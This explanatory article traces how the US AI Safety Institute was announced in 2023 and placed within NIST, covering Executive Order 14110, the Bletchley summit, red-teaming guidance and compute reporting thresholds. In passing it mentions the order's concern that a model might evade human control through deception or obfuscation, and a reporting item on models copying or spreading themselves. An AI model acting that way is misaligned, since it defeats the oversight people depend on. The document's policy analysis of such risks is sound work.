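# How the US AI Safety Institute was created and announced in 2023

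## NIST, the executive order and the Bletchley summit

The US AI Safety Institute was a United States government office that tested advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and wrote guidance on making them safe. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, an English country house where the British government was holding an international summit on the risks of AI (Sandle and Shepardson, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, Reuters, 2023). Vice President Kamala Harris also announced it that day in a speech in London. The Commerce Department, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), wrote that the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology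 (NIST), one of the department's agencies, and would help the department carry out the duties President Joe Biden had given it two days earlier in Executive Order 14110 ("the order"). Britain had announced its own AI safety institute on 26 October.

### The Commerce Department and NIST

NIST is a bureau of the Commerce Department, whose other bureaus run the census, grant patents, forecast the weather and police exports of sensitive technology. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to give American industry reliable measurements, and measurement is still its core work. Its scientists keep the atomic clocks behind official US time. They also sell reference samples, materials whose composition NIST has carefully measured, so that other laboratories can check their instruments.

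A written standard is an agreed description of how something should perform or how to test it. NIST writes some of these itself and helps industry groups write many more. Federal agencies have to follow certain NIST standards, such as those for encryption, but nearly all are voluntary for private companies. NIST does not license products and cannot fine a company that ignores its advice.

Voluntary guidance can become binding if a customer requires it in a contract or a regulator copies it into a rule. President Obama ordered NIST to produce its Cybersecurity Framework in 2013, and NIST published it in 2014 as a voluntary guide for companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure. In 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use it. The Biden administration seems to have hoped for something similar with AI. The White House wrote in *Vice President Harris Announces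 New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), a fact sheet of 1 November, that regulators considering new rules or enforcement would use the institute's technical guidance.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an AP story from November 2026, compares AI safety with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. The US government had no such regulator for AI models in 2023, and putting the new institute inside NIST did not create one. The institute's successor still relies on voluntary cooperation. Its tasks, listed on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, include helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with the companies that build AI systems.

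### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies of the executive branch. It can tell an agency to do work that existing law allows, set a deadline for it, and make several agencies cooperate. It needs no vote in Congress, which made it attractive in the autumn of 2023, when members were still arguing about what an AI law should contain.

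The Constitution limits what an executive order can do. Only Congress can pass statutes and appropriate money, so when a president gives an agency new duties by order, the agency has to pay for the work from its existing budget or ask Congress for more. Orders are also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

A president needs an existing law to impose requirements on private companies, which makes reaching them harder than instructing agencies. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence, to reach some companies. Sandle and Shepardson reported that the order required developers of AI systems that pose risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety to share their safety test results with the government before releasing the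 systems. The rest of the order mainly instructed agencies, and NIST's tasks were largely to produce guidelines and testing standards.

A more recent order shows the boundary quite neatly. In the autumn of 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today, in *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, printed parts of the text. The instruction covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents". It cannot touch the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress put into the United States Code, so the order asks the president's science adviser to draft legislative language instead. (This is why the agency's main page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), has a title that nobody at the agency would have chosen in the year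 it went online.)

Biden's officials knew that an executive order was a stopgap. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) told her London audience that the executive and legislative branches "should work together to pass laws that advance the public interest", and that they should do so quickly because the technology was moving so fast.

The executive order neither created nor named the institute, though people sometimes write that it did. The law firm Husch Blackwell noted in *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency* that Biden's direction to set up the institute came two days after the order.

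### The framework and the company promises

NIST had already published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for one in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The framework is general by design. It calls for organisations to measure a system's risks but gives much less guidance on how to test whether a particular model could, for example, help an untrained person make a pathogen. The White House said the institute would "operationalize" the framework by producing guidelines, tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for evaluating dangerous capabilities in practice. NIST had drafted the framework with a great deal of outside help and wanted to work the same way again. In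 remarks for the institute's workshop that November, NIST (2023) called the audience's help "an essential component of its success" and thanked them for their part in a public working group on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound).

By the time of the summit, the government also had voluntary commitments from 15 AI developers. Seven made them at the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined in September. The companies promised to test their models before release, report vulnerabilities, protect their models from theft and misuse, and build ways for people to tell when a picture or recording is AI-generated. According to the Commerce Department, Raimondo had helped to secure the commitments, so she had been dealing with these companies for some months when she went to Bletchley.

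The commitments themselves carried no penalties. If a company broke them by skipping a test or describing it vaguely, outsiders would have had trouble noticing, because no public body had agreed methods for checking. Harris called the promises a "minimum" baseline and an initial step. Although the announcement depended on technology companies' cooperation, she was unusually blunt about them, saying that without regulation and strong oversight some choose profit over their customers' wellbeing and the safety of communities.

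### Frontier models and red-teaming

An AI model is the trained program at the heart of an AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to do many kinds of task it was not specifically built for. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a few years, and writers disagree about where to draw the line. The executive order used a narrower legal term, "dual-use foundation model", for models that pose a serious risk to security or public safety.

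Governments focused on frontier models for two reasons. The companies that train them cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do until they try it, and the worst outcomes officials had in mind, such as the AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons that Harris mentioned in London, would most plausibly come from the strongest systems. Critics worried that this focus would draw attention away from harm that much simpler systems were already doing, a concern Harris discussed at length in her speech.

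Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to find an AI system's flaws by making it fail or misbehave. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. Testers might spend days looking for wording that gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon or write working malicious code, then report what worked so the developer can fix the flaws before the public finds them.

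Red-teaming can reveal flaws in a model but can't show that it has none, because a team that finds nothing may have lacked time, skill or access to the model. Results are also hard to compare when each company chooses its own testers and decides what counts as a failure. A measurement agency could plausibly help with this, and the White House listed red-teaming among the evaluations that the institute would carry out.

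### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had announced in June 2023 that Britain would host a global meeting on AI safety that autumn. It took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, near Milton Keynes, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War and some of the first modern computers ran. Michelle Donelan, the minister for science and technology, welcomed the guests to "the first ever global summit on Frontier AI safety" (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). The organisers wanted governments, companies and researchers to consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier, and discuss how countries could reduce them together.

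The political leaders at the summit included Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister; Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission; and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. The industry attendees included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Elon Musk, who had recently founded the AI company xAI; Nick Clegg of Meta; and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind. *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023) begins with a comment on how many sectors and countries were represented.

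Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They committed to identifying the AI risks that concerned them all and developing their own policies in response. The declaration did not create a regulator or require any particular test. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

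Raimondo spoke on the first day and Harris attended on the second. Harris announced the institute in a speech at the US Embassy in London, where she said she would join the summit "tomorrow". *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) had given this itinerary on 26 October. Some accounts, including Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, incorrectly place the speech at Bletchley Park.

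### Dates

- **26 October 2023:** Sunak announces that Britain will set up an AI Safety Institute.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The summit opens, and Raimondo and Harris announce the US institute.
- **2 November 2023:** Sunak launches the British institute on the summit's last day.
- **17 November 2023:** The US institute holds its first workshop, at the Commerce Department's building in Washington.
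- **February 2024:** Raimondo names Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, as NIST reported in *Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute*.
- **June 2025:** Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announces that the institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stays within NIST, according to NIST (2025). By 12 October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

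## What Executive Order 14110 told NIST to do

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 39 pages long in the government's official compilation and assigns work to most of the cabinet, on subjects from visas to veterans' health care. NIST's main duties take up less than a page, in section 4.1(a), and a handful of others appear in later sections. Biden formally assigned the main duties to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST. Most of these main duties had a deadline of 270 days.

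### Dual-use foundation models

Much of this work concerned what the drafters called dual-use foundation models. ("Dual-use" is a term from export control, for goods with both civilian and military uses.) Section 3(k) defines them. A model qualifies if:

- its developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learned by predicting missing parts of the data and people did not have to label examples for it;
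- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts;
- people can apply it across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation, a danger that comes from the model itself rather than from people misusing it.

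These three dangers are only examples, so a model could also qualify because of another one. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards, presumably because a determined user might get around them or a thief might remove them. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents still counts if the underlying model could help someone make one.

This definition is hard to apply. It requires measuring how good a model is at dangerous tasks and how good it could easily become, and in October 2023 there was no agreed way to do that. Most of section 4.1(a) amounts to a request that NIST supply one.

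### Guidance for developers

Section 4.1(a)(i) calls for guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST would write the guidance, which industry groups might then turn into standards.

The order's first assignment to NIST was to write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework that dealt with generative AI. Generative AI can invent facts or produce convincing fake photographs, which a bank's credit-scoring model, for example, can't do. In December 2023, NIST (2023) published a request for information to get the public's help with several of its assignments. It asked how to divide responsibility between a model's developer, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. It also asked what should count as an error or an incident, which suggests that the work was at an early stage. The companion that NIST eventually published lists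 12 risks and proposes actions for managing them.

Another companion was to extend the Secure Software Development Framework, an existing NIST guide to writing software with fewer security holes, to cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Ordinary secure coding does not address every risk to an AI model. For example, an attacker might tamper with the training data or steal the model by copying its weights, the parameters that training produces.

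The remaining item was an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The wording here is looser, since NIST only had to *launch* the initiative within 270 days and could have met the deadline without finishing any benchmarks. This was probably realistic, because a benchmark for dangerous abilities is harder to build than one for arithmetic. The questions may themselves be sensitive, and a poor score might only mean that the testers asked them badly. In its request, NIST asked whether any evaluation method would still work as models changed, or would carry over from one industry to another. On its web page *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*, NIST said it planned to organise "community evaluations or challenges" to encourage outsiders to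 develop testing methods.

### Red-teaming and testbeds

Section 4.1(a)(ii) required NIST to establish guidelines, including procedures, to enable AI developers to red-team their systems, especially dual-use foundation models. The order exempted AI that forms part of a national security system. NIST also had to develop or coordinate guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models.

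The order also told NIST to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available. The order defines a testbed as a "facility or mechanism" for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing, so software can be one. In response, NIST later offered a program called Dioptra, which lets users attack a model in various ways and measure how much worse it performs after each attack.

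NIST asked the public basic questions about red-teaming. It asked who should be on a red team, how skilled they need to be, in what order they should do things, and what they should write down. It also asked how a company can share its findings without giving away trade secrets or helping attackers, and whether a small company could afford any of this. Another question was whether testers should test the model, the product a company builds on it, or a particular deployment of that product. NIST published these questions about seven months before its deadline, and they suggest there was little settled practice to write down.

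Section 4.1(a) told NIST to advise developers on how to red-team their models, but not to test the models itself. The agency seems to have interpreted its instructions fairly broadly, because on its page about the benchmarks duty it promises "evaluation efforts" to measure the risks and impacts of AI systems in realistic conditions. The White House went further on 1 November, when it listed evaluations of dangerous capabilities among the institute's tasks.

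### How reporting rules gave the guidance weight

Section 4.1 left companies free to ignore all of this guidance, but section 4.2 tied a reporting requirement to it. Relying on the Defense Production Act, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intention to. The companies had to describe their training plans and the security around them, say who owned and held the model weights and how they protected the weights, and report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". They also had to describe what they had done to make the models safer.

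NIST's guidance would be voluntary, but its parent agency, the Department of Commerce, would collect the results of tests based on that guidance. A company expecting to submit results would have had a good reason to test the way NIST described.

The rule was weaker than it can sound in summaries such as Reuters's, which described it as a duty to share safety test results before releasing a system. Section 4.2 calls for information "on an ongoing basis", starting with planned training, so much of it would have arrived before release. But the section sets no conditions on release and gives the government no power to stop one. It also doesn't plainly order anyone to run tests, so a company that had done no testing under NIST's guidance might have had little to report on that point.

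There was a timing problem too. The reporting rule was due after 90 days and NIST's red-teaming guidelines after 270, which left a gap of about six months. The drafters filled it by asking for the results of any red-teaming a company had already done on a short list of subjects:

- making it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them;
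- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

This list differs slightly from the definition of a dual-use foundation model. It leaves out chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and deception, and it includes self-replication, which is not in the definition. The order does not explain the differences.

The Commerce Secretary also had to decide which models the rule covered, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until she did, the rule applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The rule counted both whole-number and floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions.

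Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The interim threshold covered any set of machines in one data centre that was linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Running at that maximum, a cluster at the threshold would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold for models. It would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so both would take longer in practice.

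Counting operations is useful because a company can estimate the number before it starts training, whereas it learns what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. But the count is a rough measure of danger. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a model above it might be harmless.

The biological threshold fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model especially loosely. A model trained mostly on genetic sequences could exceed the threshold without meeting the definition, because it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and has little use outside biology. The drafters gave no reason for setting this threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. They most likely thought a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen at a much smaller scale than a general model could.

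### Synthetic content and international standards

Biden gave two more jobs to the Commerce Secretary without naming NIST, but NIST's web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists both among the agency's responsibilities. In its December request, NIST described a smaller role, contributing to one job and assisting with the other.

Section 4.5(a) called for a report to the president's budget director and national security adviser on synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly modified. The report had to survey existing and possible methods for establishing where a file came from, labelling AI-generated material and detecting it when it is unlabelled. One labelling method to consider was watermarking, in which a developer embeds hard-to-remove information in a model's output. The report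 also had to cover ways to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

After the report, the Commerce Secretary had another 180 days to develop guidance on the same subjects. NIST's questions to the public focused on whether labels survive when someone edits the file, how easily malicious users can get around them, and what happens with models whose weights anyone can download.

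Under section 11(b), the Commerce Secretary had to establish a plan for working with other countries and standards organisations on AI standards. It could cover terminology, data handling, ways to verify that AI systems are trustworthy, and risk management. The Secretary had to ensure that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework guided the effort, so the plan was partly a way to spread NIST's approach abroad. AI companies sell much the same product in many countries, so conflicting national standards would cost them money. NIST asked the public how standards might affect competition and international trade, and how to represent languages with fewer resources.

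The order also gave NIST smaller jobs, such as working with the companies that make synthetic DNA on screening customers' orders for dangerous sequences. NIST had to help federal agencies evaluate differential privacy, a technique for publishing information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. It also had to produce tools to support the minimum precautions that agencies would take when their own use of AI affected people's rights or safety.

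### The deadlines

Days in the table are counted from 30 October 2023. If a deadline runs from an earlier step, the date shown is the deadline if officials used all the time they had for that step.

| Duty | Section | Days allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report on powerful models and computing clusters | 4.2(a) | 90 | 28 January 2024 |
| Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 4.4(b)(ii) | 180 | 27 April 2024 |
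| Report on synthetic content | 4.5(a) | 240 | 26 June 2024 |
| Tools for federal agencies' minimum risk practices | 10.1(d)(i) | 90 after the budget office's guidance, itself due on day 150 | 26 June 2024 |
| Generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
| Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework | 4.1(a)(i)(B) | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
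| Launch of the benchmarks initiative | 4.1(a)(i)(C) | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
| Red-teaming guidelines and testbeds | 4.1(a)(ii) | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
| Plan for international AI standards | 11(b)(i) | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
| Guidelines on differential privacy | 9(b) | 365 | 29 October 2024 |
| Guidance on synthetic content | 4.5(b) | 180 after the report | 23 December 2024 |
| Report to the president on the standards plan | 11(b)(ii) | 180 after the plan | 22 January 2025 |

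The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Timeline* also gives Friday 26 July 2024 for section 4.1(a). So does Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Seeks Comment on Safe Secure AI Guidelines* (2024), but it also lists the differential-privacy guidelines for that day, three months too early. On 26 July, the White House stressed that the day's releases were on time, as Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024) noted. Trump revoked the order two days before the last date in the table.

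Nine months was a short time to write guidance for a field with little agreed practice. Funding was also uncertain, because section 13(b) makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

### The missing institute

Executive Order 14110 does not mention an AI Safety Institute. The closest it comes is a line in section 2(a), a statement of principles, which says that safe AI requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems before people use them, but does not direct any agency to set up such an institution. The word "institute" appears in the names of NIST and the National Institutes of Health, and in two programs unrelated to testing AI for safety. The order directed the National Science Foundation to establish at least four more National AI Research Institutes, and the Small Business Administration to give some priority to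 plans for Small Business AI Innovation and Commercialization Institutes.

The order does not tell the Commerce Secretary to establish an AI office at NIST, which is odd because it calls for several other new bodies. Section 12 establishes a White House AI Council and lists 28 members besides the chair. Other sections call for an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security, an AI and Technology Talent Task Force to speed up hiring, and an AI task force at the health department. Section 5.2(g)(v) tells the Energy Secretary to establish an office to coordinate that department's AI work.

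The idea for the institute probably came before the signing, even if nobody had settled on it when the drafters finished the text. On 2 November the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, published NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), which invited companies, universities and non-profit bodies to join a consortium that would help with the work. Its list of tasks closely follows sections 4.1(a) and 4.5, including the secure-development practices, the testing environments and the tools for authenticating digital content. The notice doesn't explain what the institute is, and the institute's name appears only in the consortium's title and in a web address.

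The stamp on the notice shows that the Federal Register's office put it on public view at 8:45 a.m. on Wednesday 1 November. The Office of the Federal Register's *About Public Inspection Documents* describes a filing at that hour, for publication the next day, as a regular one. The regular timetable is in the eCFR's *Filing for Public Inspection and Publication Schedules*, part of the code of federal regulations. A paper that goes on view on a Wednesday and into print on a Thursday must normally arrive by 2 p.m. on the Monday. That Monday was 30 October, the day Biden signed the order. (The order itself went on view at 11:15 a.m. on the Tuesday, outside the regular hour, which suggests special handling.)

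If the notice followed the normal timetable, NIST had submitted it, with the institute's name in the title, by the afternoon of the signing at the latest. Agencies can arrange faster treatment, and NIST may have done so here, but an invitation to join a research consortium doesn't seem urgent enough to need it.

So the omission probably doesn't mean that the institute was an afterthought. The drafters may have settled the order's wording before other officials agreed on the institute. The White House may have left the institute out so that Harris and Raimondo had something new to announce in Britain. Or its lawyers may have thought the president didn't need to create an office that the Commerce Secretary could set up herself. The text of the order fits all three explanations about equally well. It also doesn't show who proposed the institute, or when.

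NIST's duties under the order did not depend on the institute. NIST presented the institute and the consortium as part of its response to the order in a press release, which Fierce Network's *NIST seeks collaborators for consortium supporting AI safety* (2023) reproduced. But other parts of the agency shared the work. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024) lists guidance that a separate group, the NIST AI Innovation Lab, coordinated. When NIST asked the public for help with its assignments in December 2023, seven weeks after Harris's speech in London, it didn't mention the institute.

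## Choosing a named institute and placing it in NIST

Biden's order gave NIST a list of jobs but no institute to do them, so officials still had to decide what form the work would take and which part of the government would house it. In the autumn of 2023 they had roughly six options:

- ask Congress for a new regulator;
- put a testing body in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories;
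- put it in the Department of Homeland Security;
- join a shared body led by Britain;
- leave the work to NIST with no new name;
- create a named institute inside NIST.

Officials created a named institute inside NIST. It isn't clear whether anyone formally compared all six options. Much of the case for and against each one has to come from the text of the order, the public debate that year and remarks officials made afterwards.

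### A new regulator

A regulator was the most ambitious option, and it had prominent supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most powerful AI models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. Unlike the other options, such a body could have made companies submit their models for testing and blocked the release of any that failed.

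But only Congress could grant it. In a fact sheet quoted in Government Executive's *Agencies get marching orders as White House issues AI-safety directive* (2023), the White House acknowledged that "more action will be required" and promised to keep working with Congress on bipartisan legislation. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that what the government could compel companies to disclose was "ultimately a congressional question". He also said that Biden and his staff had concluded very early that they couldn't move at "typical government speed" on AI, and waiting for a divided Congress to act would have been even slower.

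Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, gave a different reason for why it wasn't a regulator in a July 2024 interview, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She said existing regulators could already deal with AI in lending or hiring decisions, while the institute looked at the underlying frontier models, which were so new and changing so fast that it had to be nimble. This is a fair argument against writing binding rules too early, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Biden could not have set up a licensing agency on his own even if the technology had been settled.

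Buchanan was more emphatic that December, saying in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that NIST was "totally non-regulatory" and that companies worked with the institute "on a 100 percent voluntary basis". He had a reason to stress this, because Trump had just won the election after promising to revoke the order, and Buchanan was arguing that both parties could support the institute's work.

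### How the order divided the work

The administration had less freedom in choosing where to place the institute than in choosing its form, because Biden had already divided the work on AI safety among several departments.

| Who | Task | Section | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through NIST | Guidelines for developers, including on red-teaming, and a benchmarks initiative | 4.1(a) | 270 |
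| Commerce | Collect company reports on powerful models and computing clusters | 4.2(a) | 90 |
| Energy | Plan for tools and testbeds to evaluate AI models | 4.1(b) | 270 |
| Homeland Security | Build NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into guidelines for critical infrastructure | 4.3(a)(iii) | 180 |
| Homeland Security | Set up an advisory AI Safety and Security Board | 4.3(a)(v) | No deadline |
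| Homeland Security | Study how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.4(a)(i) | 180 |
| Defense | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | 4.4(a)(ii) | 120 |
| White House AI Council | Coordinate all of the above | 12 | No deadline |

On the wording alone, the Department of Energy had a better claim than NIST to house an institute that tests models, because it had to develop tests, while NIST had to advise developers on testing. At a minimum, Energy's tools had to show whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threat. They also had to cover "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, including models that did not exist yet. The department also had to develop guardrails against these risks. Its laboratories include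 Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, so it already had some of the world's largest computers and staff with the necessary clearances.

Energy's task was narrow, though. The White House let the department do the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against" these security threats. NIST's wider list covered matters such as labelling synthetic content, which has little to do with a weapons laboratory. Secrecy would probably have been a problem too, because laboratories that handle weapons secrets restrict who can visit and what staff can publish, and the institute's founders wanted universities and campaign groups to take part.

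The government could also use Energy's experts without placing the institute there. Kelly told CSIS that the institute drew on Energy, Homeland Security and the health department for biological risks, and on the defence and intelligence agencies for cybersecurity. Buchanan said employees at AI companies had told him they knew little about the overlap between AI and biology and were grateful for help from Energy and Defense. Both were describing 2024, so their remarks show that the arrangement was workable, but not that anyone had planned it in 2023.

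Splitting the work risked duplication. Commerce had to coordinate its guidelines with Energy and Homeland Security, but Energy had no matching duty. Section 4.1(b) required it to coordinate only with other agencies responsible for a sector of critical infrastructure, such as water or banking, and only where the Energy Secretary thought it appropriate. Commerce and Energy could easily have built overlapping tests for the same biological risks while Homeland Security and Defense studied those risks separately. The main safeguard was the White House AI Council, where both Commerce and Energy had seats. Bruce Reed, the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired it.

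### The case for and against Homeland Security

Homeland Security had a plausible claim as well. It coordinates the protection of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure, and its weapons study had to end in a report to the president recommending how to regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication or use of dangerous models. The department was also going to get a body with a confusingly similar name, the AI Safety and Security Board, but this was an advisory committee of outside experts and officials, with no laboratory and no testing duties.

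On infrastructure, Homeland Security's work mostly followed NIST's. The department had to incorporate NIST's framework into its guidelines. Once the guidelines were complete, the president's national security adviser and budget director had 240 days to coordinate agencies' steps towards making all or part of them mandatory. This is probably the best argument for a non-regulatory host that one can draw from the order. NIST could keep writing voluntary guidance with companies taking part, and agencies with legal powers could make the useful parts binding.

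There was also a political reason to avoid Homeland Security, although no official seems to have given it in public. In 2022 the department announced a Disinformation Governance Board and met such an outcry that the administration froze millions of dollars in research contracts. An AI testing body in the same department would have faced the same suspicion of policing speech. Senator Ted Cruz recalled the episode in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was then the senior Republican. Choosing NIST did not spare the administration this kind of attack, since Cruz also complained in the letter of "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards".

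### Keeping the testers and the enforcers apart

Commerce was going to receive the company reports no matter who wrote the testing guidance. Buchanan explained on the Washington AI Network podcast that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, had the power to demand them. The bureau would base its questions to companies on the institute's guidance.

Placing the institute in NIST put both the guidance and the companies' reports under one cabinet member, Gina Raimondo, but different staff handled them. A company could show an unreleased model to NIST's scientists without giving it to the officials who could compel the company to report. This may have made companies more willing to cooperate. The arrangement would have been harder to set up if Energy had hosted the institute, because the guidance and the reports would have belonged to two departments.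 Buchanan did not describe the separation as deliberate, and it may simply have followed from where the existing powers were.

### A British-led body, or no new name

Joining a shared body would have given the United States the least control of any option. Britain wanted its own institute to serve as an international hub, and one large team could have avoided repeating the same tests and competing for the same few experts. But a shared body could not have done NIST's job, because the order made the Commerce Secretary responsible for the guidance. American companies would also have had to show unreleased models to a foreign government, and federal agencies would have had to share what they knew about weapons. The Department of Commerce (2023) instead promised that the new institute would work with the British one "to align and coordinate" their activities.

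Leaving the work to NIST under its own name would have been the simplest course, and section 4.1(a) required nothing more. NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework without an institute. It had also tested commercial AI for years through its Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which companies submit their software and NIST measures its error rates.

The name also gave foreign institutes an obvious counterpart and companies a single office to call. It must have helped with recruitment too. Kelly told Gregory Allen in a CSIS interview that her job combined creating "a nimble startup" with working inside a government, and it's easier to hire people for a startup than for a list of duties in an executive order. She also said that it was unusual for one government body to combine testing, guidance and research, but that the three had to inform one another because so many basic questions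 about AI safety were still open. That is a reasonable argument for one team with one director, and it would have been harder to make for duties scattered around NIST.

A new name could not make the institute permanent, however. Brookings, another Washington think tank, later described it as set up "on a temporary basis" inside NIST. The arrangement also put at risk NIST's reputation among companies and governments as a neutral technical agency. After Trump returned to office, FedScoop reported a complaint by Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating the safety of models. He wanted it to concentrate more on standards. Kratsios was speaking as a political opponent and with hindsight, but officials could have foreseen the objection in 2023, because judging particular companies'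 products is a different and more contentious job for a standards agency.

### Anthropic's proposal to fund NIST

The idea of giving NIST a bigger role in AI testing came well before the order. The AI company Anthropic set out one of the clearest versions in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), published on 20 April while Congress was considering the Commerce Department's budget. Anthropic argued that regulators can't set sensible rules for AI systems until someone can measure what the systems do. Its researchers had found that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, and that people discover others only after release. There was no widely agreed method for assessing these risks. Anthropic called NIST "the natural place" for the work because it had more than a century of experience in measurement.

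In a separate memo, Anthropic asked Congress for 22 more positions and $15 million above the 2023 level. NIST had already requested $5 million and an estimated 11 positions of that increase, so Anthropic was asking for a further $10 million and about 11 positions. It said the 22 positions would double the number of staff working on AI programmes, which implies that NIST had only about 22 such staff.

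Anthropic presented more money for NIST as the modest choice. Others were calling for new federal agencies, an international body or a pause in AI development. The company said these ideas had merit, but that its own proposal was "shovel ready". Jack Clark, a co-founder, told VentureBeat that it was something the government could do "today that doesn't require anything too wild". Anthropic had an obvious interest, since it would be subject to whatever the government chose, and a measurement agency would restrict it less than a licensing one. But it said better measurement should complement regulation, audits and companies' own controls.

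Anthropic didn't treat NIST as the only possible centre either. Later in 2023, it responded to a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and considered the agency as a possible coordinating body that would set standards with NIST.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic's proposal led to the institute. The institute was consistent with the proposal, and officials dealing with the company over its voluntary commitments that summer could well have known about it. But anyone looking for a federal agency that measured AI systems in 2023 would have found NIST quickly, and Congress had already turned to it for the AI Risk Management Framework. Anthropic's request was also rather different, since it asked Congress for money and staff and did not propose a new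 institute. The president could create an institute but could not appropriate money.

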